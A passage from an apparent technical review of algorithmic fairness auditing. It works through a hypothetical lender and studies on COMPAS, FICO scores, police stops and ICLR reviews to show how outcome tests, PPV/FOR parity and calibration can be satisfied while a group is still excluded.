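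The threshold test depends more than the other tests on the assumed shape of the risk distributions. Gaebler and Goel object that it is sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone do not determine its estimates. *The Cross-Context Threshold Test* (Yuan and Ye, 2026) illustrates the problem with 146,491 records of pedestrian stops in New York around dusk from 2008 to 2012. Darkness makes it harder for officers to see a person's race before a stop, but the people on the street should be much the same shortly before and after nightfall. When Yuan and Ye fitted the threshold test separately to stops in daylight and darkness, it estimated very different risk distributions for the same racial group.

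Their version of the test requires each group to have the same risk distribution in daylight and in the dark, and a threshold that is no higher in the dark. In a simulation of 50 precincts with known biases, it found more of the biased precincts than the original test did, but the original estimated the thresholds more accurately. The simulated data met both added requirements, which favoured the new version.

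The threshold test would be of limited use against the example lender. An auditor could treat the lender's branches like police departments, but with only two groups, the unknowns outnumber the observed rates however many branches there are. D branches give 4D observed rates, while the model has 4D + 2 unknowns even after the simplifying assumption. The auditor would have to make up the difference with prior assumptions.

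Other researchers have tried different ways to study people at the margin. Simoiu and colleagues describe a 2001 model by Knowles and others in which drivers carry less contraband if they expect more searches, until the hit rate equals the threshold and the plain outcome test works. Critics replied that this requires every driver to know how likely a search is. Gaebler and Goel describe another approach, which compares decision-makers who differ in strictness and receive cases more or less at random. It gives direct evidence about people at the margin, but few lenders or police forces assign cases that way.

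### Requiring two signs of a higher bar

Gaebler and Goel's robust outcome test combines the two simple tests without estimating a threshold. For a benefit, it indicates that a group faced a higher bar only if the group had both a lower acceptance rate and a higher PPV. For a burden such as a search, a higher search rate and a lower PPV indicate that the group faced a lower bar. Otherwise the test is inconclusive.

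The test assumes the monotone likelihood ratio property. This means that group B's share of the people with a given true probability of success must either never fall or never rise as that probability increases. The example lender meets this condition because group B makes up three quarters of the applicants at 0.1, half at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and a quarter at 0.9.

Under this assumption, at any common threshold, the group with the lower base rate has an acceptance rate and a PPV no higher than the other group's. Suppose one group has a lower acceptance rate and a higher PPV than another. A common threshold could not have produced its higher PPV if its base rate is lower, or its lower acceptance rate if its base rate is higher. A more lenient threshold for that group would make the pattern even harder to produce, so the group must have faced a stricter threshold.

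The main theorem assumes continuous scores and strict thresholds. A more general version in Gaebler and Goel's supplement covers scores that take only a few values and decision-makers who do not apply a strict cutoff. That version applies to the example lender, including the lottery in the exact-parity rule. In the following table, group A always has a threshold of 0.5, an acceptance rate of 0.70 and a PPV of 0.729. The table's verdicts ignore sampling error.

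| Rule for group B | Acceptance rate | PPV | Outcome test | Robust test | True position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.660 | Higher bar for A | Inconclusive | Same bar |
| Exact parity | 0.35 | 0.729 | No difference | Inconclusive | Higher bar for B |
| Threshold 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.767 | Higher bar for B | Higher bar for B | Higher bar for B |

The robust test corrects the error of flagging the single-threshold rule. But it also fails to flag the exact-parity rule, because it flags a rule only when group B's PPV is strictly higher. An auditor who gets an inconclusive result therefore cannot tell an honest lender from one that has refused 150 more applicants from group B.

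Adding the acceptance rate to the test cannot help here. When the monotone likelihood ratio property holds, the group with the lower base rate usually has a lower acceptance rate, and never a higher one, even under a common threshold. In the example, group B already has a lower acceptance rate, the first sign of discrimination, before the lender does anything wrong. The verdict therefore depends entirely on PPV, and the lender can raise group B's threshold exactly as far as it could under the plain outcome test.

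For group A, the robust test is weaker than the outcome test. If the lender raises group A's threshold to 0.7 and leaves group B's at 0.5, it accepts 500 people from each group, with PPVs of 0.820 for group A and 0.660 for group B. The outcome test correctly indicates a higher threshold for group A. The robust test is inconclusive because group A's acceptance rate is no lower than group B's. The acceptance-rate condition that prevents a false accusation under the single-threshold rule therefore also lets the lender exclude 200 group A applicants without the robust test detecting it.

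Gaebler and Goel acknowledge that the test often misses small or moderate differences in thresholds when base rates are far apart. They also say an inconclusive result may mean that there was no discrimination or that the test failed to find it.

If the assumption fails, even a positive finding can be wrong. Suppose the lender had a third group, in which 400 applicants each had a 0.9 probability of repaying and 600 had a 0.1 probability. Its base rate would be 0.42, the same as group B's. At the common threshold of 0.5, the lender would accept 40% of the group, with a PPV of 0.900. The new group would have a lower acceptance rate and a higher PPV than group A, so the robust test would wrongly indicate that it faced a higher bar. This happens because the lender can separate good and bad risks much more sharply in the new group. Gaebler and Goel's 2024 preprint gives a less extreme example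 with a common threshold of 50%, in which one group has a lending rate of 38% and a repayment rate of 67%, and the other has rates of 50% and 62%.

### The robust test on real decisions

Gaebler and Goel checked the assumption in data on loan applicants, criminal defendants, pedestrians stopped by police and law school applicants. They estimated each person's risk and found that the racial make-up mostly shifted in one direction as estimated risk increased. The risk estimates were approximate because, for instance, the loan data contained repayment outcomes only for people who had received loans.

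They then simulated decisions in these populations with many combinations of thresholds for Black and white people. When the robust test was conclusive, it almost always correctly identified which group faced discrimination, despite the exceptions to the assumption. The plain outcome test often indicated discrimination against the group with the more lenient threshold. The robust test was inconclusive most often for law school admissions, where base rates differed most.

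Gaebler and Goel also applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies in 2022. It indicated that 33 agencies discriminated against Black people when deciding whom to search, and that 32 discriminated against Hispanic people. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The plain outcome test suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people. Gaebler and Goel find this implausible given earlier research, and count it against the outcome test. They could not check their own assumption in the California data, because officers recorded many details only when they carried out a search. They are confident in it because of the similar pattern among stopped pedestrians.

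*Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) adapts the test to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It studies 10,416 submissions from 2019 to 2025 that had borderline reviewer scores and needed a decision from a senior reviewer, called an area chair. This version of the test compares papers with similar scores and uses measures such as later citations as signs of quality, so Gaebler and Goel's guarantee does not fully apply.

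Among accepted papers with similar scores, those from countries outside a group of rich Western democracies later received more citations. An auditor using only the plain outcome test would conclude that area chairs had held these papers to a higher standard. But area chairs had accepted papers from those countries at a slightly higher rate than other papers with the same scores, so the combined test did not support that conclusion.

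Papers without an author from a top-25 institution showed the opposite pattern. Area chairs accepted them at a rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower than other papers with the same scores, but the accepted ones later received fewer citations. The combined test again gave no evidence of a higher bar. Ibrahim and colleagues do not treat this as proof of fairness, partly because well-known institutions may attract citations for reasons other than quality. Area chairs may also have used an author's institution as an accurate guide to quality, although double-blind review is meant to prevent this. An outcome test may miss such use, because papers at the margin would then turn out equally well in both groups.

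## Does checking the rejected as well close the gap?

Decision-level sufficiency requires equal FOR as well as equal PPV. The exact-parity rule raises the example lender's threshold for group B until the PPVs match, but the FORs still differ, at 0.254 in group B and 0.233 in group A.

With a calibrated score, FOR is the average score of the people the lender refuses. When the lender raises the threshold, the newly refused people have higher scores than everyone it was already refusing, so the average goes up. In the notation used earlier for PPV,

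dFOR/dt = f(t) (t − FOR(t)) / P(S < t).

This is never negative, because everyone below the threshold has a score lower than t. A higher threshold therefore raises PPV and FOR together:

| Threshold | PPV, group A | FOR, group A | PPV, group B | FOR, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.633 | 0.100 | 0.557 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.729 | 0.233 | 0.660 | 0.180 |
| 0.7 | 0.820 | 0.340 | 0.767 | 0.271 |
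| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.443 | 0.900 | 0.367 |

FOR is a weak check on threshold manipulation. At the common threshold of 0.5, group B has the lower FOR as well as the lower PPV, so the lender can refuse 100 of the 200 group B applicants at 0.5 before the FORs meet at 0.233, and 150 before the PPVs meet at 0.729. If the lender keeps group A's rule unchanged, no rule for group B can match both figures, so an auditor who checks both will always find a difference. But infra-marginality distorts FOR as well as PPV, so the auditor will also find a difference if the lender uses the same threshold for everyone. In that case group A's refused applicants are the better risks, which could suggest that group A faced the higher bar.

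The difference is also hard to measure. With 300 refusals in group A and 650 in group B, the FOR gap under the exact-parity rule is about 0.7 standard errors. To calculate it at all, an auditor would need to know which refused applicants would have repaid. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*, argue that sufficiency-based measures apply more widely than separation-based ones because lenders do not know whether declined applicants would have repaid. That advantage applies only to PPV, since FOR needs the same missing outcomes.

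### Passing the full test with 13 random refusals

The lender can satisfy both halves of sufficiency without giving group B a single extra loan. It keeps the exact-parity rule for group B and refuses about 13 of the 700 group A applicants it would otherwise accept, choosing them at random. Random refusals leave group A's PPV at 0.729. The 13 people join 300 refused applicants who are much worse risks on average, and this raises group A's FOR:

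(70 + 13 × 0.729) / (300 + 13) = 0.254.

The exact number is 12.96, so the lender would refuse each of the 700 people with probability 1/54. In expectation, both groups then have a PPV of 0.729 and an FOR of 0.254, and the decisions satisfy sufficiency exactly. The TPR is 0.863 in group A and 0.607 in group B. The lender loses about 6 of its 480 units of profit, and all 150 group B applicants it turned away to match the PPVs still have no loans.

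### What the base rate implies

This works because of an identity that links a group's base rate to its PPV and FOR. Everyone who would repay is either accepted or refused, so if μ is the share of the group that the lender accepts,

base rate = μ · PPV + (1 − μ) · FOR.

For group A after the random refusals, this gives 0.687 × 0.729 + 0.313 × 0.254 = 0.58. Solving for μ gives

μ = (base rate − FOR) / (PPV − FOR).

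Two groups that share a PPV and an FOR therefore have no freedom left in their acceptance rates. The gap between those rates is

μ_A − μ_B = (base rate of A − base rate of B) / (PPV − FOR).

The denominator is less than 1 unless the lender makes no mistakes, so sufficiency makes the gap in acceptance rates larger than the gap in base rates. For the example lender, the base rates differ by 16 percentage points, while the acceptance rates differ by 20 points under the common threshold and by 34 points once the decisions satisfy sufficiency.

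The identity also shows how many creditworthy people the lender reaches. A group's TPR is μ · PPV divided by its base rate. If both groups have the same PPV and FOR, then

TPR of B / TPR of A = (1 − FOR / base rate of B) / (1 − FOR / base rate of A).

The ratio depends only on the base rates and the shared FOR. It is 0.70 at an FOR of 0.254 and falls towards zero as the FOR approaches 0.42. That is group B's base rate, and the group's FOR would equal it if the lender refused everyone in the group.

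Suppose the lender wants almost no borrowers from group B. As shown earlier, it can satisfy PPV parity with just 35 loans to the group, which would leave group B's FOR at 0.409. To pass the full test, the lender would also have to raise group A's FOR to that level by refusing about 165 of the 700 accepted group A applicants at random, losing about 75 units of profit. The FOR requirement therefore makes exclusion more expensive, because the lender must turn away good customers from group A too. But the lender can still pass when applicants who would repay have a 67% chance of a loan in group A and a 6% chance in group B.

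A lender can satisfy sufficiency even by excluding a group completely. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* notes that a rule that predicts group membership always meets the formal definition. If the lender accepts everyone in group A and nobody in group B, PPV is undefined for group B and FOR is undefined for group A, so the auditor has nothing to compare. A usable test therefore has to require a minimum number of acceptances and refusals in each group.

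### The region of possible PPV–FOR pairs

The lender can adjust both groups' rules, so it helps to know every combination of PPV and FOR that a group's scores allow. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* finds these combinations for calibrated scores with finitely many values, and for rules that consider only score and group but may use lotteries. On a graph with PPV on the horizontal axis and FOR on the vertical axis, each group's starting point is where both equal its base rate, which is what accepting people at random would produce. Any useful rule has a higher PPV and a lower FOR, so it lies below and to the right of that point.

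For a given acceptance rate, accepting people from the highest score down gives the lowest possible FOR and the highest possible PPV. These best pairs form the boundary of the region. The boundary starts with a horizontal stretch, where the lender refuses only people with the lowest score, and ends with a vertical stretch, where the lender accepts only people with the highest score. Arcs join the two stretches. Ordinary thresholds produce the corners where the pieces meet, such as the pairs in the table above. Reaching the points between corners requires a lottery among people with the same score.

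The lender can reach pairs inside the boundary by making its decisions less informative. It can apply the best rule to a random part of the group and decide the rest by a lottery with the same acceptance rate. As the lottery's share grows, the pair moves in a straight line towards the starting point. Each of these lines stays within the region, so the region is star-convex.

Decisions satisfy sufficiency when both groups have the same PPV and the same FOR, so that pair of values must lie in both groups' regions. The shared PPV must be higher than the larger base rate, and the shared FOR must be lower than the smaller one. In general, the boundary of the overlap follows whichever group has the higher minimum FOR at each PPV. The lender can use a threshold for that group, with a lottery at the cut-off if necessary. The other group could have a lower FOR at the same PPV, so the lender has to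 make worse decisions for that group to match the two.

None of the example lender's ordinary thresholds for group A gives the same pair as any of its thresholds for group B, so it cannot satisfy sufficiency without lotteries. With lotteries it has many options. All the rules in this table satisfy the full test:

| Rule | Accepted, A and B | PPV | FOR | TPR, group A | TPR, group B | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
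| Keep B's threshold at 0.5 and accept 133 of A's applicants at 0.3 | 833 and 500 | 0.660 | 0.180 | 0.948 | 0.786 | 427 |
| Exact parity, with 13 random refusals in A | 687 and 350 | 0.729 | 0.254 | 0.863 | 0.607 | 474 |
| Lotteries at 0.5 in both groups | 667 and 333 | 0.740 | 0.260 | 0.851 | 0.587 | 480 |
| Raise A's threshold to 0.7 and accept 67 of B's applicants at 0.7 | 500 and 167 | 0.820 | 0.340 | 0.707 | 0.325 | 427 |
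| 35 loans to B, with 165 random refusals in A | 535 and 35 | 0.729 | 0.409 | 0.673 | 0.061 | 261 |

Group B's TPR ranges from 0.786 to 0.061 across these rules, but an auditor who checks only sufficiency cannot tell them apart. Throughout the overlap, PPV exceeds FOR by at most 0.48, so the gap in acceptance rates is always at least 33 percentage points. The first rule in the table produces this gap by accepting more of group A while leaving decisions for group B unchanged.

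The rule with lotteries at 0.5 earns 480 units, the same as the common threshold, because applicants who score 0.5 break even on average. Under this rule, those applicants have a five-in-six chance of a loan in group A and a one-in-six chance in group B. The lender can therefore satisfy full sufficiency without giving up any profit, even though about 83 creditworthy people in group B lose their loans.

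### Finding the most accurate rule

*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* also gives an algorithm for choosing among the rules that satisfy sufficiency. For a fixed overall acceptance rate, a higher PPV always lowers the expected loss, so the best rule lies on the boundary of the overlap. The algorithm moves along this boundary from the lowest possible PPV to the highest. It splits the range wherever either group's boundary has a corner, because a single formula describes each group between corners. The two formulas cross at most twice within a piece, and a quadratic equation gives the crossings. After determining which group sets the limit, the algorithm solves another quadratic to find candidates for the lowest loss and compares them with the ends of the piece.

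The algorithm needs only the scores, the group labels and the share of people at each score. The paper tests it on US credit scores from the company FICO, counting not defaulting as the positive outcome. The most accurate unconstrained rule is right 88.2% of the time. Its PPV is 0.910 for white people and 0.785 for Black people, and its FOR is 0.198 for white people and 0.129 for Black people. The most accurate rule that satisfies sufficiency is right 86.8% of the time, with a PPV of 0.912 and an FOR of 0.235 for both groups.

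The PPV for white borrowers barely changes, so almost all of the adjustment comes from a stricter threshold for Black applicants. The share of refused Black applicants who would not have defaulted rises from 13% to 23%. The algorithm is designed only for accuracy and sufficiency, yet it raises the threshold for the group with the lower success rate, as the example lender does.

For COMPAS, the paper uses ProPublica's data and again looks for the most accurate rule that satisfies sufficiency. The rule selects all Black defendants with a score of at least 5. No plain threshold works for white defendants, so their rule is randomised, and the nearest threshold is a score of at least 6. Accuracy is 65.6%, compared with 66.3% for the best unconstrained rule. For Black defendants, PPV is 0.681 and FOR is 0.362 under the unconstrained rule, compared with 0.645 and 0.335 under the sufficient rule.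 Lower values of both mean a lower threshold, so sufficiency leads the algorithm to flag more Black defendants as likely to reoffend. The calculation assumes that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffend at the same rate, which is only roughly true of COMPAS.

The method also works when calibration is imperfect. If no score is wrong by more than ε, the gaps in PPV and FOR are at most 2ε each. In the paper's test on California census data, a model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. In each of 100 random splits, the calibrated scores were estimated from training data and the decisions were tested on other people. The average PPV gap between men and women fell from 3.6 percentage points to 0.5, and the FOR gap from 3.3 points to 0.4. Accuracy fell from 81.9% to 81.7%.

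A decision-maker could instead use the algorithm to choose the sufficient rule that comes closest to separation. The paper measures distance from separation by comparing each group's TPR and FPR with those of the whole population and averaging the differences over everyone. For the example lender, this distance is 0.062 under the common threshold. Of the rules that satisfy sufficiency, the one with lotteries at 0.5 comes closest to separation, but its distance is 0.128, more than twice as large.

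Sufficiency is harder to satisfy with more groups, because every group's region must overlap with all the others. With enough groups, they may share no pair of PPV and FOR values unless the rule accepts or refuses whole groups. The paper suggests aiming for small differences in PPV and FOR in such cases.

### Unfairness within a group

A lender that refuses applicants at random treats some of them worse than less qualified members of their own group. Of the 13 group A applicants refused at random, five or six would typically score 0.9, while the lender accepts nearly all the group A applicants who score 0.5. Baumann and colleagues call a rule fair within a group if everyone it selects has a higher probability of the positive outcome than everyone it rejects. They prove that the most profitable rule satisfying sufficiency violates this condition in all but one of the groups.

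Their proof relies on the same regions, drawn for scores that vary continuously. Once the groups share a PPV, normally at most one of them also has the right FOR. For the other groups, the lender must change how many people it accepts without changing the average score of those accepted, which a threshold cannot do. It could, for example, toss a weighted coin for each person above a cut-off. In all three of their simulated lending populations, the lender had to treat the group with the higher base rate this way.

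There is an exception where the groups' boundaries cross, because both groups can then use their best rule at the same PPV and FOR. The example lender's lotteries at 0.5 fall at such a crossing. No applicant loses out to someone with a lower score, although the lottery separates people with equal scores. The crossing is also the most profitable point in this example because applicants at the cut-off break even, but that need not hold in general. On the FICO and COMPAS data, the most accurate rule was a threshold for Black people but not for white people, so the unfairness within a group did arise.

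### When PPV parity excludes the best applicants

PPV parity alone can produce a more extreme form of unfairness within a group. In a simulation by Baumann and colleagues, a bank refused a small group's most reliable borrowers. Once PPV is fixed at a profitable level, such a bank looks for the largest set of applicants whose average score equals that level.

If the target is higher than the group's base rate, the bank starts with the best applicants and works down until their average score falls to the target. If the target is lower than the base rate, the bank gets the largest suitable set by starting with the worst applicants and working up until the average rises to the target. To give group A a PPV of 0.55, the example lender would have to accept everyone except about 86 of the 300 applicants who score 0.9. It has no reason to choose such a low target, since it loses money on applicants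 below 0.5, but a bank that loses less from a default might.

Zeng and colleagues found a condition that rules this out. When the threshold that would be best without any fairness requirement is applied to every group, the lowest resulting PPV must be at least as high as the highest base rate. If so, every optimal rule under PPV parity accepts each group's members from the top down, with a possible lottery at the cut-off. The condition always holds if no group's base rate exceeds the threshold, because the average score of those accepted cannot be below the threshold. It is therefore easiest to meet when mistaken acceptances are serious or when few people qualify.

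The simulations by Baumann and colleagues show both sides of this condition. In addition to the two populations described earlier, they included one with almost equal base rates and the same unconstrained threshold of 0.30:

| Population | Base rates | PPVs at a threshold of 0.30 | Condition of Zeng and colleagues | Best rule under PPV parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar groups of equal size | 0.58 and 0.60 | 0.65 and 0.63 | Holds | Accept above 0.27 and above 0.33 |
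| Different groups of equal size | 0.39 and 0.60 | 0.51 and 0.63 | Fails | Accept above 0.44 and above 0.08 |
| Different groups, the second a tenth the size of the first | 0.39 and 0.60 | 0.51 and 0.63 | Fails | Accept above 0.37 and below 0.84 |

In the population with similar groups, PPV parity lowered the threshold for the group with the slightly lower base rate, because that group's more spread-out scores gave it the higher PPV at the common threshold. Whether parity raises or lowers a group's threshold depends on how its PPV at the common threshold compares with the other group's. A group with a clearly lower base rate and a similarly shaped score distribution will usually have the lower PPV.

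The two populations with different groups have the same PPVs and base rates, and both fail the condition, but the bank refuses the best applicants in only one of them. So the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Group size also matters. When the group with the higher base rate is small, lowering its PPV costs the bank little, while raising the other group's PPV would require refusing many profitable customers.

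Zeng and colleagues prove that if the condition fails and the group with the low PPV makes up a large enough majority, no optimal rule can use thresholds from the top down. Their proof covers only very lopsided populations. For the simulated bank, it would require a majority of more than 99%, but Baumann and colleagues found the effect with a majority of 91%.

Zeng and colleagues' algorithm estimates each person's probability of the positive outcome, checks the condition, and then searches for thresholds that equalise PPV. If the condition fails, they recommend another fairness measure. They tested the algorithm on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, by predicting 27 attributes and comparing women with men. Only one attribute, "young", failed the check. For "attractive", the algorithm reduced the total PPV disparity from 0.169 to 0.075, while accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 82.5%. For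 "big lips", the disparity fell from 0.115 to 0.023 and accuracy from 71.7% to 70.6%.

PPV parity is attractive because achieving it lowers accuracy only slightly, but this also makes accuracy a poor measure of who bears the burden. For instance, the exact-parity rule is as accurate as the common threshold.

### Detention under different priorities

Baumann and colleagues' COMPAS experiment shows how much a parity rule's effect depends on what the decision-maker values. The decision-maker described earlier most wants to avoid releasing reoffenders, and the experiment also included two with other priorities. The table gives the best detention thresholds for white and non-white defendants, whose base rates of reoffending were 0.40 and 0.49.

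| Decision-maker's priority | No fairness rule, both groups | PPV parity, white and non-white | FOR parity, white and non-white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes equally bad | 0.50 | 0.52 and 0.49 | 0.57 and 0.47 |
| Detaining someone who would not reoffend is ten times as bad | 0.85 | 0.84 and 0.85 | 0.98 and 0.62 |
| Releasing someone who reoffends is ten times as bad | 0.15 | 0.27 and 0.05 | 0.16 and 0.15 |

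FOR parity gives non-white defendants a lower threshold under all three priorities. The effect is largest for the decision-maker who most wants to avoid detaining people without cause. Under the common threshold of 0.85, 38% of released white defendants and 46% of released non-white defendants reoffend. FOR parity brings both rates to 40% by detaining many more non-white defendants and hardly any white ones.

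A rough calculation from the identity linking base rate, PPV and FOR shows the share of non-white defendants who are detained rising from under a tenth to about a quarter. Their PPV falls from 0.92 to 0.76, so the proportion of those detained who would not have reoffended rises from about 8% to 24%. Detaining such people is the mistake this decision-maker considers worst.

PPV parity has almost no effect under the same priority, because the two groups' PPVs are already nearly equal at 0.85. Baumann and colleagues conclude that equal PPV or equal FOR at one threshold is no evidence that a prediction model is fair in general. They use this to criticise Northpointe's defence of COMPAS, because a court with different priorities would choose a different threshold and could find a large gap.

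When releasing a reoffender is the worse mistake, PPV parity leads to detaining almost all non-white defendants. Baumann and colleagues note that if that group were much smaller, the best rule would instead release its highest-risk members. So a parity requirement could lead a decision-maker who cares most about preventing crime to release the defendants most likely to reoffend.

### Manipulators and honest optimisers

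One cannot tell a lender's motive from its decisions alone. One lender may raise group B's threshold to exclude its members, using parity as cover, while another may simply look for the most profitable rule that satisfies sufficiency. In the example, the manipulator who follows the exact-parity rule with 13 random refusals accepts 350 people from group B. The honest optimiser, who uses the lotteries at 0.5, accepts 333, which is slightly worse for group B.

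Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, in *Fair Machine Learning Through Post-processing*, argue that any rational decision-maker would leave out a group's most promising members if that were the best way to achieve PPV parity. On this view, the requirement is at fault. Punishing bad intent might deter a manipulator, but a decision-maker who is simply optimising will keep excluding those members as long as that is the best way to meet the requirement.

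An auditor who knows a lender's costs and scores can still detect crude manipulation by comparing the lender's profit with the highest profit possible under the same requirement. The rule with only 35 loans to group B earns 261 units when 480 are possible, and neither profit-seeking nor compliance explains the shortfall. But the manipulator with 350 loans gives up only about 1% of its profit, which errors in estimating the scores could easily explain.

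Checking Zeng and colleagues' condition before imposing PPV parity would not protect group B either. The condition concerns the order in which a lender accepts people within each group, and does not require the same threshold across groups. The example lender meets it, because the lower of the two groups' PPVs at the common threshold (0.660) exceeds the higher of their base rates (0.58). Yet the lender's most profitable rules under PPV parity all give a group A applicant with a score of 0.5 a better chance of a loan than a group B applicant with the same score.

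## Can a calibrated score be gamed as well?

The manipulations described so far changed the lender's decisions but not its scores. Calibration by group depends only on scores and outcomes, so decisions cannot affect it. If the example lender raises group B's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, none of the 200 group B applicants who score 0.7 gets a loan, but 140 of them would still repay one.

The lender can therefore equalise PPVs by moving a threshold, but it cannot make a miscalibrated score calibrated by doing so. Calibration also gives no assurance about the thresholds that someone later applies to a score. The lender's score is equally well calibrated whether the lender applies a single threshold to everyone or refuses everyone in group B.

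This independence holds only for the original scores. Many risk tools report categories such as "low" and "high", and a decision-maker who chooses where the categories begin is choosing thresholds. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that, with two categories, calibration amounts to equal PPV and equal FOR. If the lender uses the rule with 13 random refusals and relabels "accepted" as 0.729 and "refused" as 0.254, it has a two-valued score that is calibrated in both groups.

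Corbett-Davies and Goel give an example in which three risk categories have different cut-offs for two groups, but both groups reoffend at the same rate within each category. A court that detains everyone in the top category would detain some members of one group and release equally risky members of the other. Using the same cut-offs for both groups often leaves a coarse scale slightly miscalibrated, though never by more than one step. A larger gap, such as the two-point difference they found between women and men on COMPAS, must have another cause.

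### Discarding information

A lender can game even the original scores by making them less informative. Suppose it gives every applicant in group B a score of 0.42, the group's base rate. Of the 1,000 people with that score, 420 would repay, so the score is calibrated. The lender then applies its threshold of 0.5 to everybody, which accepts 700 people from group A and rejects everyone in group B, including the 100 applicants who each have a 90% chance of repaying.

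Pooling people within a group always preserves calibration, because the share of the pool who would repay equals the average of their original scores. In *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) prove more generally that if a decision-maker discards or merges any of the information about applicants, the best prediction from what remains, together with group membership, is still calibrated by group.

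Calibration does fix a group's average score. As *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) shows, the scores of everyone in a group must add up to the number of people in it with the positive outcome. The lender can squeeze group B's scores together, but it cannot move their average away from 0.42. This protects a group whose base rate exceeds the threshold. Let b be the base rate, t the threshold and m the highest original score. Accepted members average at most m and refused members average less than t, so the accepted share μ must satisfy

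μ > (b − t) / (m − t).

For group A this is 0.08/0.4, or 0.2. By pooling, the lender could cut group A's acceptances from 700 to just over 200, but no further. Group B has no such minimum, because its base rate is below the threshold.

The lender can also reproduce the exact-parity rule by pooling only some of group B. It takes 150 of the 200 applicants at 0.5 and 150 of the 300 at 0.1, chosen at random, and gives all 300 their average score of 0.3. Group B now has 100, 200, 50, 500 and 150 applicants at the five scores, and every score is still accurate. A common threshold of 0.5 accepts 350 of them.

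| Method | Treatment of equal scores | Accepted from B | PPV, B | TPR, B | Profit from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores, common threshold | Same in both groups | 500 | 0.660 | 0.786 | 160 |
| Original scores, exact-parity rule | Stricter for B at 0.5 | 350 | 0.729 | 0.607 | 160 |
| Partly pooled scores, common threshold | Same in both groups | 350 | 0.729 | 0.607 | 160 |
| Everyone in B at 0.42, common threshold | Same in both groups | 0 | Undefined | 0 | 0 |

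Under the partly pooled score, an auditor would find calibrated scores, one threshold and equal PPVs. A check at the margin would also find no problem, because in both groups the lender accepts everyone with a reported score of 0.5, and half of them repay. Yet as many creditworthy applicants lose their loans as under the exact-parity rule.

### Redlining

Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this kind of manipulation to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. They imagine a bank that wants to avoid lending to black applicants. Within each zip code (a US postal district), black and white applicants default at similar rates, but black applicants tend to live in zip codes where more people default. The bank scores applicants by zip code alone, ignoring information such as income and credit history. Black and white applicants with the same score default about equally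 often, so the score is calibrated by race. The bank can then cite the score to justify refusing nearly all black applicants, including many it would have accepted if it had used all its information.

When the decision is a burden, a decision-maker can discriminate by discarding information about the group it favours. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) describes a court official who wants to release every white defendant. Among both black and white defendants, a fifth would reoffend. The official uses prior arrests and other details to sort black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but gives every white defendant a risk of 20%. Both sets of scores are calibrated. With a common detention threshold of 30%, the official detains the black defendants scored at 40% and no white defendants.

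Moving a threshold and discarding information can exclude the same people, but they leave different evidence. If groups have different thresholds, some people with equal scores get different decisions, and anyone who has the scores and decisions can see it. Information is discarded before the score exists, so the scores and decisions alone don't reveal it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also note that race-specific thresholds would probably trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding test US courts apply under the equal protection clause. A common threshold appears to avoid that problem, even if the score has deliberately been made coarse for one race.

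Redesigning a calibrated score can also help applicants. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) constructs scores for a lender that accepts only people with at least about a 90% chance of repaying. The scores are calibrated both for applicants with more education and for those with less, and the lender's single cut-off gives both groups the same TPR. Compared with the common practice of leaving out sensitive information, this method gave creditworthy applicants in both groups a better chance of a loan and reduced the lender's losses.

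### Is the score coarse or the group unpredictable?

An auditor who has only scores and outcomes cannot tell whether a score was made coarse on purpose. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show how to make such a score by adding random noise to a group's risk estimates and fitting a new model to the result. The new scores are calibrated but cluster around the group's average, as they would if the available data were poor. The researchers conclude that auditors must inspect the algorithm itself. They found no evidence that any organisation had discarded information on purpose, but warned that carelessness could have the same effect.

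In *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness*, Garg, Kim and Reingold (2019) recommend checking how informative scores are in each group. They call one calibrated score a refinement of a coarser one if, for any value v, the finer score averages v among people whose coarser score is v. They prove that when a lender accepts a fixed share of applicants, highest scores first, using a refinement never lowers TPR or PPV and never raises FPR. For example, the lender's original score refines the constant score of 0.42. If the lender accepts half of group B using the original score, TPR is 0.786 and FPR is 0.293. With the constant score, the lender has to choose at random, and both rates are 0.5.

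A simple measure of what a calibrated score leaves unknown is the average of s(1 − s), the variance of the outcome given the score s. With the original scores, this average is 0.170 in both groups. For group B, it rises to 0.182 under partial pooling and to 0.244 when everyone scores 0.42. An auditor would easily notice the constant score but might dismiss the smaller increase under partial pooling.

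Such differences also arise without manipulation. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) found that VantageScore 3.0, a widely used US credit score, predicted later defaults 7% to 9% less well for minority or low-income mortgage applicants. Garg, Kim and Reingold say that a group's scores may be less informative because its members' outcomes are harder to predict or because the model lost more information about them, and that it can be impossible to know which. A gap is therefore a reason to examine the lender's data, but it doesn't prove discrimination.

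### Calibration without trying

Calibration is also a weak requirement because ordinary training often achieves it, as it did for the income model described earlier. Most prediction models learn by minimising a loss, such as the average squared difference between score and outcome. If a score is too low by δ for some members of a group, correcting it lowers their average squared loss by δ². A model whose loss is close to the lowest possible therefore cannot have many large errors of this kind.

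Liu and colleagues turn this idea into a bound. They compare a model's loss with that of the best possible score, which uses all the available features and group membership. With squared loss, the average gap between a model's scores and the true rates within groups is at most

4 √(model's loss − lowest possible loss).

The bound for one group is 2 √(excess loss / group's share of the population), so it is weaker for small groups. If the excess loss is 0.0001, the average gap is at most about 0.03 for a group that makes up half the population, but could be as large as 0.2 for a group that makes up 1%.

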